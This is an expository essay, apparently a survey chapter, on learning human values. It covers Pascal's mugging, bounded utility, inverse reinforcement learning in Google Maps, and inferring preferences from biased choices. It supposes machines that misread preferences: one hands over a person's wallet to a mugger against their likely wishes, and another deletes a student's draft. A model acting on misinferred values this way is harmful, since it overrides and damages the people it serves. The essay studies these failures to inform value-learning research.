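*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act over time and whose utility depends on what they perceive. If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, however much the agent has learned. Strictly speaking, such an agent would therefore have no basis for choosing between paying the mugger and refusing.

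De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. The agent could rule out some computable worlds, or have a utility function that no program can compute. Its utility could depend on the world instead of its perceptions, just as people care about their friends and not only about seeing them, though the theorem might extend to some of these functions too. The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that expected utility converges. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) in effect adopts this remedy. It extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns by weighing all computable hypotheses, to continuous utility functions, which roughly means that the distant future makes little difference to utility. If there are finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step, a continuous utility function is bounded.

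### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) uses a different story to show that a bound has drawbacks too. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

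Each trade looks good, but the whole series looks terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking gambles must be timid, reckless or intransitive. Following a timid ranking means rejecting some trade of this kind, however large the new prize. Following a reckless ranking means giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. No utility function can represent an intransitive ranking. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility function is bounded above and reckless if it is unbounded above.

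Ordinary caution does not prevent the mugging, because the mugger can promise more. Buchak's cautious person, who squares the probability of an improvement, would give Pascal's probability of 1 in 10¹⁶ a weight of 1 in 10³². The mugger would then have to promise more than 10³² happy days instead of more than 10¹⁶.

### What refusing costs

Suppose Pascal's utility can never exceed a million utils. A promise with a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of being kept is then worth at most a ten-billionth of a util, so Pascal keeps the wallet. The axioms also give a reason for a bound when gambles can have infinitely many prizes. If a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility, so does any chance of getting the ticket. Then no weighted coin flip between the ticket and nothing could be exactly as good as a banana, which violates continuity. Beckstead and Thomas trace this point to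 the economist Kenneth Arrow.

Suppose an agent has a bounded utility function, and ten billion years of happy life come very close to its upper limit. One coin toss gives those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent prefers the first toss, because the extra second of misery matters more to it than the extra happy years. Resisting Yudkowsky's threat also requires a limit on how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas find that limit even less plausible, since further years of misery do not seem to matter less and less.

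A bound on the value of the whole world has stranger effects. If distant galaxies already contain enough good lives, helping people here adds almost no utility. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but cannot quite rule out that someone forged them. An agent with bounded utility may prefer an act that helps a few people if the records are false to one that helps everyone if they are true, even though the records are probably true. This is because a world with a happy past is already near the limit. These objections are weaker against someone whose utility levels off only for further happy days of their own.

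Another way to refuse the mugger is to ignore any outcome whose probability falls below some threshold. But then the answer depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. "Ten years of happy life" covers countless slightly different lives, each improbable enough to ignore. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by grouping outcomes, so that if the chance of doing at least as well as a given prize is below the threshold, the prize serves only as a tie-breaker. But then saving one life with a probability just above the threshold beats saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize still beats any certain good. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, an online essay on how to choose a principled threshold, concedes that some arbitrariness remains.

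A third response is to give large claims a lower prior probability. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* credits the economist Robin Hanson with a "leverage penalty". If the probability that one person can decide the fate of N others falls in proportion to N, the mugger gains nothing by making a bigger threat. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also rule out claims that deserve to be taken seriously. A penalty on the amount of computation a hypothesis needs has the same fault because it favours the theory that the galaxies are small lights on a painted backdrop. De Blanc's theorem also limits such penalties. If utility is computable and unbounded, and the prior gives every computable world a nonzero probability, the sums can converge only if some worlds are so improbable that no computable rule can set a positive lower bound on their probabilities.

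Some people may refuse the mugger for reasons unrelated to the size of the stakes. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* observes that a policy of ignoring all blackmail justifies refusing Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not Bostrom's, who makes an offer. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* rebuilds the mugging so that the victim cannot just call the mugger a liar either. Its version relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

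### The case for accepting such gambles

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that a tiny chance of enough moral value is better than a certainty of a modest amount. Part of the argument is that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people instinctively treat 1% as zero, their refusal to pay a mugger is weak evidence about whether they should.

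Wilkinson also argues from consistency. If one gamble is better than another, it should stay better when every outcome's value is multiplied by the same positive number. The ranking also should not depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, which no present choice can affect. Anyone who rejects tiny chances of vast value must either give up at least one of these principles or accept that minute differences in probability can change a gamble's value enormously.

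Wilkinson makes this case for moral choices, where many people take many gambles and some succeed. Wilkinson grants that a person who lives only once has some reason to refuse such gambles in choices about their own life, and Bostrom's Pascal faces a choice of this kind because he is gambling for his own happy days. A reckless agent, which will accept any odds for a large enough finite prize, will also, on very weak further assumptions, prefer any chance of an infinite prize to every finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, because it can never be completely certain that the research will fail.

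People who have thought hard about these cases therefore still disagree, as they did about Allais's lotteries. Yudkowsky still refused the gamble after reflection, while Wilkinson came to accept similar ones.

### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a machine watches someone turn down Bostrom's mugger and tries to infer the person's utility function. At least three kinds of people would refuse, though they would behave differently in other situations. One gains a util from each happy day up to a million days, and nothing after that. Another has no such limit but ignores any chance below one in a million. A third has no limit and ignores no chance, however small, but thinks the mugger is far less likely to keep the promise than Pascal did.

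| Choice | Bounded utility | Ignores small chances | Disbelieves the mugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million happy days for certain, or a coin toss for ten million | Takes the million | Tosses the coin | Tosses the coin |
| A one-minute safety check that removes a 1 in 2 million chance of death | Does the check | Skips it | Does the check |
| One happy day in exchange for a verified 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |

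The safety check is worth doing for someone with 20,000 happy days left, because it saves an average of a hundredth of a day, or about 14 minutes. It is also the only one of these choices that a machine could observe in ordinary life. Even then, a person who skips the check may believe that the risk is zero. Different combinations of beliefs and utilities can explain the same choices, so an observer who sees only choices may not be able to tell which combination is right. The other two choices involve prizes that nobody can offer, so the machine would have to rely on what people say they would do.

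If the machine cannot determine which explanation is right, it might average the candidate utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas show that a person who is unsure which theory of value is true, and who averages the theories this way, becomes reckless if any of them is unbounded, because the average is then unbounded too.

The same would happen to the machine. Suppose it is 99% sure that the person's utility stops at a million utils and 1% sure that it has no bound. It shares Pascal's estimate of the mugger's honesty, and the mugger promises 10,000 quadrillion happy days. Under the unbounded function, the offer has an expected value of 1,000 utils, and 1% of that is 10, which is more than the wallet is worth. The machine therefore hands over the wallet, although it is 99% sure that the person would not want it to.

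## Google Maps and the inference of rewards from routes

An observer can learn little from a single choice, but people choose between roads millions of times a day. Two routes to the same place can differ in journey time, hills, safety, scenery and road surface, and few travellers could put a number on how much each of these matters to them. Google inferred such numbers from the routes people took, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which searches for a reward function that would explain a record of behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy. Google Maps is the largest published application of IRL, as Rawat and Rust note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

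### Which rewards make a policy optimal

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) gave the first algorithms for the problem. In the simplest case, an observer knows every state, every action, how likely each action is to lead to each state, and a person's whole policy. The observer also knows that the policy is optimal, and has to find a reward function that makes it so.

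Suppose the reward depends only on the state. Let V(s) be the return the person can expect from state s onwards by following the observed policy. If the person takes action a* in state s, then for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Each side of the inequality averages V over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. A driver who turns left at a junction must therefore expect to do at least as well from the left road as from the right one. Oh derives the inequality in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The reward for being in s is the same whatever the person does next, so it drops out of the comparison. A reward function makes the policy optimal exactly when the inequality holds in every state.

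A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because V is then zero in every state and the inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. A driver who cares about nothing might take any route, including the one we observe. If the reward can also depend on the action, the test excludes no behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy, in any environment, is optimal under some reward function.

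Ng and Russell responded by picking the reward function under which the observed actions beat the alternatives by the largest margin. This excludes a reward function that is zero everywhere, but it works badly on real drivers, who miss turnings and care about things the observer has not recorded. Two drivers with the same start and destination may also take different roads, and no reward function can make each road clearly better than the other.

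### Making better routes more probable

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed instead that people take better routes more often. They describe each route by its features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. A route's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by a weight, and its probability is

P(route) = exp(reward of route) / Z,

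where Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all the routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from the principle of maximum entropy. The observed trips have some average number of motorway miles, left turns and so on, and many probability distributions over routes would produce the same averages. Ziebart and colleagues choose the most evenly spread of these, which has the exponential form, because any other would favour some routes for reasons other than their features.

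Suppose commuters can take a main road, which needs 12 minutes, or a track, which needs 10 minutes but has one unpaved kilometre. Of 100 observed trips, 80 use the main road. To keep the example short, fix the weight of a minute at −0.5 and start the weight of an unpaved kilometre at 0. The main road has a reward of −6 and the track has a reward of −5, so the predicted share for the main road is

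exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−5)] = 0.27.

The model therefore predicts an average of 0.73 unpaved kilometres per trip, while the commuters averaged 0.20. The algorithm changes each weight in proportion to the observed average minus the predicted one. With a step size of 1, the weight of an unpaved kilometre moves from 0 to −0.53. The model now predicts that 62% of trips take the track, which is still too many, so the weight keeps falling until it settles at about −2.39. The track's reward is then −7.39, and the model predicts that 80% of trips take the main road, which matches the observed share. At these weights, an unpaved kilometre is as bad as 4.8 minutes of driving.

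Researchers use the same formula for many kinds of choice and call it Boltzmann rationality. If option i has utility uᵢ, the person picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(βuᵢ) / Σ exp(βuⱼ).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. The commuter example uses β = 1.

The probability of each route depends on whether the formula applies to whole routes or to single turns. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), applied it to single actions, valuing each by its best possible continuation. Ziebart and colleagues compare the two versions on three equally good routes from A to B. One route leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road and separate later. Each route has a probability of one third if the formula applies to whole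 routes. If it applies to each turn, the separate route gets one half and the others get one quarter each, and these probabilities change for the return journey from B to A, although the roads are the same.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS data covered more than 100,000 miles. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The predicted routes matched 78.8% of the distance the drivers drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The action-by-action version matched 77.3%.

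### The same method at the scale of the world

Pittsburgh's road network had about 300,000 segments. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023) worked with 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips, collected over two weeks with identifying details removed. Their largest reward model has 360 million parameters, nearly all of them weights for individual stretches of road. They trained a separate model for each region of the world, which took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

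Most of the computation goes into working out which routes the current rewards predict, which the computer must do each time it adjusts the weights. The maximum entropy method considers every possible route to the destination. A shortest-path algorithm needs much less computation, but it finds only the best route and copes badly with drivers who deviate from it. Barnes and colleagues combined the two. Their model spreads probability over all the possible continuations for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and after that assumes that the driver follows the best route.

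An infinite horizon gives the maximum entropy method, and a horizon of one step gives Ramachandran and Amir's version. With a horizon of ten steps, the method was more accurate than either and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this may also be closer to how people plan, considering many nearby options and approximating the rest of the journey.

They then checked how often the model's best route exactly matched the one a traveller had taken. They compared the model's match rate with those of the fastest route and a baseline that adds hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

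| Share of trips matched exactly | Fastest route | Hand-tuned penalties | Inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, worldwide | 38.9% | 42.8% | 49.6% |
| Two-wheelers, nine cities | 45.1% | 44.8% | 55.6% |

Barnes and colleagues report these gains over the hand-tuned baseline in relative terms, as 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they round to 16–24% in their headline figure. In absolute terms, the routes predicted from the inferred rewards exactly matched about seven more car trips in every hundred, and about half of all car trips still differed somewhere from the prediction. An exact match is a strict test, though, because the average car trip has about 100 road segments. The measured overlap between predicted and actual driving routes improved only from 69% to 72%.

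The new horizon added little accuracy. With the same reward model, the best earlier IRL methods came within 0.4% of the new method's accuracy for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The weights for individual roads mattered more. In the nine test cities, the hand-tuned baseline matched 42.7% of car trips, a simple reward built from general road features matched 45.5%, and the full model matched 50.3%.

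### What a matched route measures

The reward a model infers for a particular road may not reflect anything the traveller cares about. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham, England, that was marked as private in the map data because it had a gate, so Google Maps sent people on a long detour. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through, so the model assigned a large positive reward to that stretch of road.

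This improved the directions, but Nottingham's drivers don't particularly value the gate. They knew the road was open, and the map data were wrong. The model could not correct its description of the world, so the correction went into the reward. If the gate were permanently locked, a machine that treated the reward as a preference would infer that the drivers had lost something they valued highly.

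Each regional model predicts routes less well outside its own region, which Barnes and colleagues describe as evidence of local preferences. Local preferences would produce that result, but so would local errors in the map or road conditions missing from the data.

The match rate also depends on which trips count as evidence. Barnes and colleagues removed trips that contained loops or were unusually long, because such trips are often errors. But someone who takes a longer route for the view produces much the same data as someone who is lost. The trips also came from people who were navigating with Google Maps. Some of them probably took a road because the app had suggested it, and for those trips the match rate partly measures the app's influence on its users.

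The match rate measures how well the model predicts what people do. Someone may drive along a busy road every morning out of habit and prefer a quieter one once a friend points it out. A model that predicted the busy road would still score a match. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that some of the rewards they infer will not reflect what users truly prefer, because the recorded routes are imperfect. To find out which ones, Google could show drivers their usual route beside an alternative and explain the differences, as the experimenters did with Allais's lotteries. Barnes and colleagues mention live experiments with Maps users, but report no user judgements of this kind.

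Predicting drivers' choices may be good enough for recommending routes, since drivers can ignore a poor suggestion, and following one delays them by only a few minutes. An ambitious value learner would use the inferred rewards in situations where nobody has yet made a choice, so those rewards would have to match what people value.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data, so more data cannot always show which one is right. This problem arises even if people are fully rational or err only at random.

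For example, weights of −0.5 per minute and −2.39 per unpaved kilometre predict that 80% of the commuters will take the main road, but so do weights of −1 and −3.39. If roadworks add two minutes to the main road, the first weights still favour the main road, at −7 against −7.39, but the second favour the track, at −13.39 against −14. A million more trips from before the roadworks would not settle which route to recommend, but trips between other places could, and Google has data on many of those.

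Other ambiguities remain no matter how many journeys the observer sees on the same roads. The simplest is scale, which is as arbitrary for rewards as for utilities. If a person follows the Boltzmann formula, doubling the rewards and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so the data determine only the product of β and the rewards.

Reward shaping is less obvious. For example, a driver who can turn left or right at a junction and then drive home might have either of two sets of rewards.

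| Part of the journey | Plain rewards | Shaped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | −3 | +7 |
| Left road to home | −2 | −12 |
| Turning right | −3 | −3 |
| Right road to home | −4 | −4 |

Under both sets of rewards, going left totals −5 and going right totals −7. The shaped rewards add 10 when the driver reaches the left road and subtract 10 when the driver leaves it. In general, one can add γh(s′) − h(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where h is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. Over a whole journey, the intermediate terms cancel. The remaining terms depend only on where the journey starts and ends, so they cannot affect the choice of route.

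Suppose a diversion sends everyone who turns left onto a third road, from which the drive home has a reward of −8. Under the plain rewards, left totals −11 and right still totals −7, so the driver should turn right. A machine that has recorded +7 for the act of turning left calculates a total of −1 for left, so it recommends turning left. If it had attached the extra 10 to reaching the left road, it would have dropped the bonus after the diversion and correctly recommended turning right. But before the diversion, turning left and reaching the left road always happened together, so the data didn't show which one carried the bonus. Google largely avoids this problem because a stretch of road still joins the same two junctions whatever happens elsewhere.

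Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out the full extent of the ambiguity for a person who follows a version of the Boltzmann formula. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the person takes action a in state s. With β = 1, choose any function V at all, and the reward function

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

will produce exactly the observed behaviour, with V as the value of each state. With 100 junctions and three exits from each, there are 300 rewards to find. The exit probabilities at each junction add up to 1, so the observer has only 200 independent facts, and 100 numbers remain free.

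Setting the value function V to zero everywhere gives r = log π, which describes a driver who never thinks ahead and gets more enjoyment from the turns they take more often. This reward function fits the data as well as the true one, so we cannot tell from behaviour in one fixed environment whether people value something for its own sake or for what it leads to.

### The economists' version

Economists had already derived the same formula from different assumptions. Daniel McFadden used it for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987 with dynamic discrete choice models. In these models, the person makes no errors and always picks the option with the highest total value. That total is the sum of a value the observer can estimate and an extra amount only the person knows. If the extra amounts follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the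 choice probabilities for the observer have the same exponential form as in Boltzmann rationality. Rawat and Rust show that the models for sequences of choices also match, and that maximum entropy IRL is nearly identical to the economists' model.

The two fields can therefore fit the same weights to the same trips and interpret the trips differently, because the choice probabilities don't favour either interpretation. In the commuter example, 20 people in every 100 take the track. If the formula describes errors, as Ramachandran and Amir assumed, a machine that steers those 20 to the main road is helping them. But if it describes hidden reasons, the machine is getting in their way, since some of them may be dropping a child at a school beside the track.

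Economists also faced the identification problem when predicting how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had very high taxes on new cars. The researchers inferred Danes' preferences for cars under the existing taxes and used them to predict the effects of lower taxes. Such a prediction can fail if the inferred preferences fit only the old conditions.

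One common solution is to assume that the reward for one action in each state is known. In a study of people who read fiction in instalments, for example, the researchers set the reward for giving up the story to zero and measured the other rewards against it. This makes the remaining rewards unique, but if the assumed value is wrong, the model can fit past behaviour perfectly and still mispredict what people will do under new conditions.

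Economists usually also assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The Nottingham gate shows what can happen when the observer's beliefs about the world differ from the driver's. Occasionally researchers can assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so one study took that reward as given and inferred how likely players thought different serves were to succeed.

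### Watching people under different conditions

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by changing the environment and watching what people do. After the diversion, the driver with plain rewards turns right, but the shaped rewards, recorded as rewards for turning, do not predict this. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour in two environments determines the reward function up to an added constant, provided that the person's rewards stay the same and the actions' consequences differ enough between the two. Behaviour under two different discount factors can do the same. Without Boltzmann noise, the scale of the rewards also stays unknown.

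Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let an experimenter choose environments so that each one rules out as many candidate reward functions as possible. If the experimenter has only a limited set to choose from, trying all of them gives the most information available, but some ambiguity may remain. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the machine does worse than the person would have, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour. The goal is to keep the number of surprises low, even if the machine never learns the exact reward function.

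*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gave the first guarantees on how many demonstrations a learner needs when it can choose the environments. A driving simulator, for instance, can easily change the road conditions, but each demonstration takes up a skilled driver's time. The paper's algorithm first tries every available environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it repeatedly picks the environment where a demonstration would add the most information about rewards that are still uncertain and matter for good performance.

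Increasing the number of rounds of demonstrations tenfold cuts the loss from acting on the inferred rewards to about a tenth. This rate does not depend on how many environments are available. In experiments, the method needed as few as a fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods to learn rewards that worked equally well across environments. In an environment outside the available set, some error may remain no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees.

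These guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows, and that the demonstrator follows the Boltzmann model with a known β. Villin and colleagues extend their results to demonstrators who depart from the model, but with an extra error proportional to how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy. For people with systematic biases, that error could be large, and more demonstrations would not remove it.

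## The donut shop experiment and the inference of preferences from biased choices

A person sets off by the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop near the end of the walk, and goes in. An observer who assumes that people err only at random will find this hard to explain, because someone who wanted donuts would have gone to a nearer branch of the same chain, and someone who wanted the cafe would have kept walking. Most people would guess that the walker gave in to temptation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that can reach the same explanation, because it infers a walker's biases along with their preferences.

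### Hyperbolic discounting

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which the discount factor is the same for every step. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward after a delay of d has the weight

1 / (1 + kd),

where k sets how steeply the person discounts. The weight falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

Suppose k = 1 and the delay is in days. Then $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. But $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44, so the person now prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. An exponential discounter never does this, because each extra day of delay reduces value by the same proportion. Experimenters have seen such reversals in people, which is one reason many behavioural scientists prefer the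 hyperbolic formula.

The formula does not specify whether people foresee the change of mind when they plan. Evans and colleagues call a planner who foresees it sophisticated and one who doesn't naive. Their example has two walkers, Alice (naive) and Beth (sophisticated), with the same preferences. For illustration, suppose both value donuts at 10 and the cafe at 28, with k = 1 and delay measured in steps. The nearest donut shop is two steps from the start. The cafe is five steps away, and the direct route passes a second donut shop at step three.

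At the start, the nearest donuts are worth 10/3 = 3.33 and the cafe is worth 28/6 = 4.67, so Alice heads for the cafe. She expects to walk past the second shop, because its donuts are then worth only 10/4 = 2.5. But when she reaches its door, the donuts are worth 10 and the cafe, two steps further on, is worth 28/3 = 9.33, so she goes in.

Beth knows that she would do the same. She takes a seven-step detour that avoids the shop, because the cafe's discounted value by that route is 28/8 = 3.5, which is higher than that of the nearest donuts. If the cafe were worth 25 to her, its discounted value by the detour would be only 3.13, and she would go straight to the nearest donut shop. An observer could then easily miss that she values the cafe two and a half times as much as the donuts.

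### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The program considers many possible walkers. Each has some utility for every restaurant, some beliefs about which restaurants are open, a value of k and a level of random error, and each is either naive, sophisticated or free of discounting. The program starts with a uniform prior over each of these properties, works out how probable the observed steps would be for each walker, and updates by Bayes' rule:

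P(walker | steps) ∝ P(steps | walker) × P(walker).

After her walk, Alice may still be either very erratic or a naive planner who values the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist them. In the example, where donuts have a utility of 10, the second explanation requires the cafe's utility to be between 20 and 30. Beth's detour passes a noodle shop, so if the shop is closed and she might not know that, she could also have been heading there.

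One case combines three walks by the same person, who ends up at a donut shop twice and at the cafe once. Evans and colleagues' program assigns a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the cafe, whereas a program that only counted choices would infer a preference for donuts. On the cafe trip, the walker took Beth's detour, which makes sense for someone avoiding temptation, and the same susceptibility to temptation can explain the two donut trips. Without time inconsistency, the model has to treat the detour as random error, and it infers a preference for donuts.

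A probability of 0.59 is not much better than even. It also depends on the prior, which gave a fair amount of probability to very erratic walkers. When Evans and colleagues made high levels of error less probable in the prior, the probability that the walker preferred the cafe rose.

### The human judges

The walker was fictional, so Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with those of people who saw the same maps. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had gone to the cafe on two earlier trips. They then rated four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety.

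In the second experiment, people had no information about earlier trips or what the walker knew, and they wrote their own explanations, 31 for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. False beliefs and simple preferences now came up more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known about the nearer donut shop, or might have liked the second one better. The program also rated temptation lower, because temptation explains the walk only within a narrow range of utilities.

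The third experiment showed 50 people the three walks with two visits to a donut shop, and 27 of them (54%) thought that the walker preferred the cafe. Random guessing could easily produce that result. It does show that many people don't simply count choices, but it is weak support for the program's 0.59.

Agreement with human judges also doesn't prove the program right. The judges and the program could share a mistaken theory of temptation, and the walker is invented, so there is no true preference to check their answers against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard as a priority for later work.

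### Which of the walker's preferences counts

The program treats the utility before discounting as the walker's real preference and the discount as a bias. So it counts what Alice wanted when she set out for the cafe as her real preference, rather than what she wanted at the donut shop's door. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows how much depends on a choice like this. In its example, gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards has 30. With k = 1, a person at home values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they join. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

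Skalse and Abate point out that "the best policy" has no single meaning for such a person. It could include the exercise, as the person at home wants, or leave it out, as the person at the gym wants. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces this conflict. They also prove that when a person discounts in any other way, behaviour alone does not generally reveal enough about the rewards to identify the correct optimal policy, even if the observer has unlimited data and knows the discount function.

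People's later reflections on their choices could supply some of the missing information. Evans and colleagues mention a smoker who regrets each cigarette, and that regret is a reason to count the smoking as a mistake. If a walker were still glad the next day to have stopped for donuts, that would be a reason to doubt that they really preferred the cafe. The program uses no such evidence because its only data are the steps people take.

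### When the model of the person is wrong

Hyperbolic discounting is only one of many biases, and a machine may model the wrong one. In an essay, Steinhardt and Evans describe errors a machine can make about what people can do, what they know and what they plan. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, and the machine assumes that they knew it was closed, it may infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the machine may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

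Steinhardt and Evans also simulate a person who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. A rational person would do it on the first day or never, since waiting gains nothing. After six days of delay, a model that assumes rationality with random errors therefore assigns a very high probability to the person not caring about the task. When the person then finishes it, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began, because the model treats the whole sequence as error. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the person not caring.

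Better prediction may not correct such mistakes. Suppose someone does boring tasks for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal, but has small errors about how the tasks lead to it, may do worse. Steinhardt and Evans accept that it is reasonable to reply that a person working towards a goal does the tasks in a particular way, which the model with the goal would predict in more detail. But they note that in language modelling, systems that treated text as a chain of words long predicted it better than systems built on grammar.

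Adding the wrong bias to the model can make matters worse. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, works late into the night and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, as people commonly do. A machine that modeled only hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

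### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner, the procedure that turns a person's rewards into actions, and then searched for the rewards that would make this network act as the person had. Armstrong and Mindermann had already proved that the planner and the rewards cannot both be inferred from behaviour alone, so Shah and colleagues needed further assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and tried two ways of supplying the other assumptions they needed.

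Their first method uses tasks where the person's rewards are known. The network trains on 7,000 of these to learn how the person plans, then infers the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method has no known rewards but assumes the person plans fairly well. It starts with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusts the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit what the person does.

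These tests used twelve simulated people, who moved around small grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Six made no random errors. One of these had no bias, and the others were naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. The other six were versions of these that did make random errors. Shah and colleagues scored each method by having an optimal planner act on the inferred rewards and measuring what share of the highest possible true reward it collected. The table gives some of the results. The column for a learned planner shows the first method.

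| Simulated person | Network that assumes no errors | Network that assumes Boltzmann errors | Network with a learned planner | Exact calculation that assumes no errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Naive discounter | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 96.1% |
| Unbiased, noisy | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Naive discounter, noisy | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
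| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 8.7% |
| Average of all twelve | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions, and so did the second method, at about 86%. Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because for an unbiased person without noise, an exact calculation reached 98.1%, while the learned planners reached about 87%. They concluded that the loss from a neural network's imprecision outweighs the gain from learning the biases.

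The full results are more favorable to learning than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation did well on biased people who made no random errors, probably because they still reached the best square and so revealed where it was. It often failed badly when people made random errors, as real people do. An exact calculation that allowed for these errors might have beaten everything else in the table, but it would again have needed a correct assumption about them.

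Another result supports Steinhardt and Evans's warning about prediction. Shah and colleagues ran a version of the second method that did not start from a good planner. It predicted 72.4% of the unbiased person's moves in new grids, more than any other method, but its inferred rewards earned only 2.6% of the maximum. The exact calculation predicted 25.7% of the moves, the fewest of any method, but earned 98.1% of the maximum, the most of any method. Several moves are often equally good in these grids, which lowers every method's predictive accuracy.

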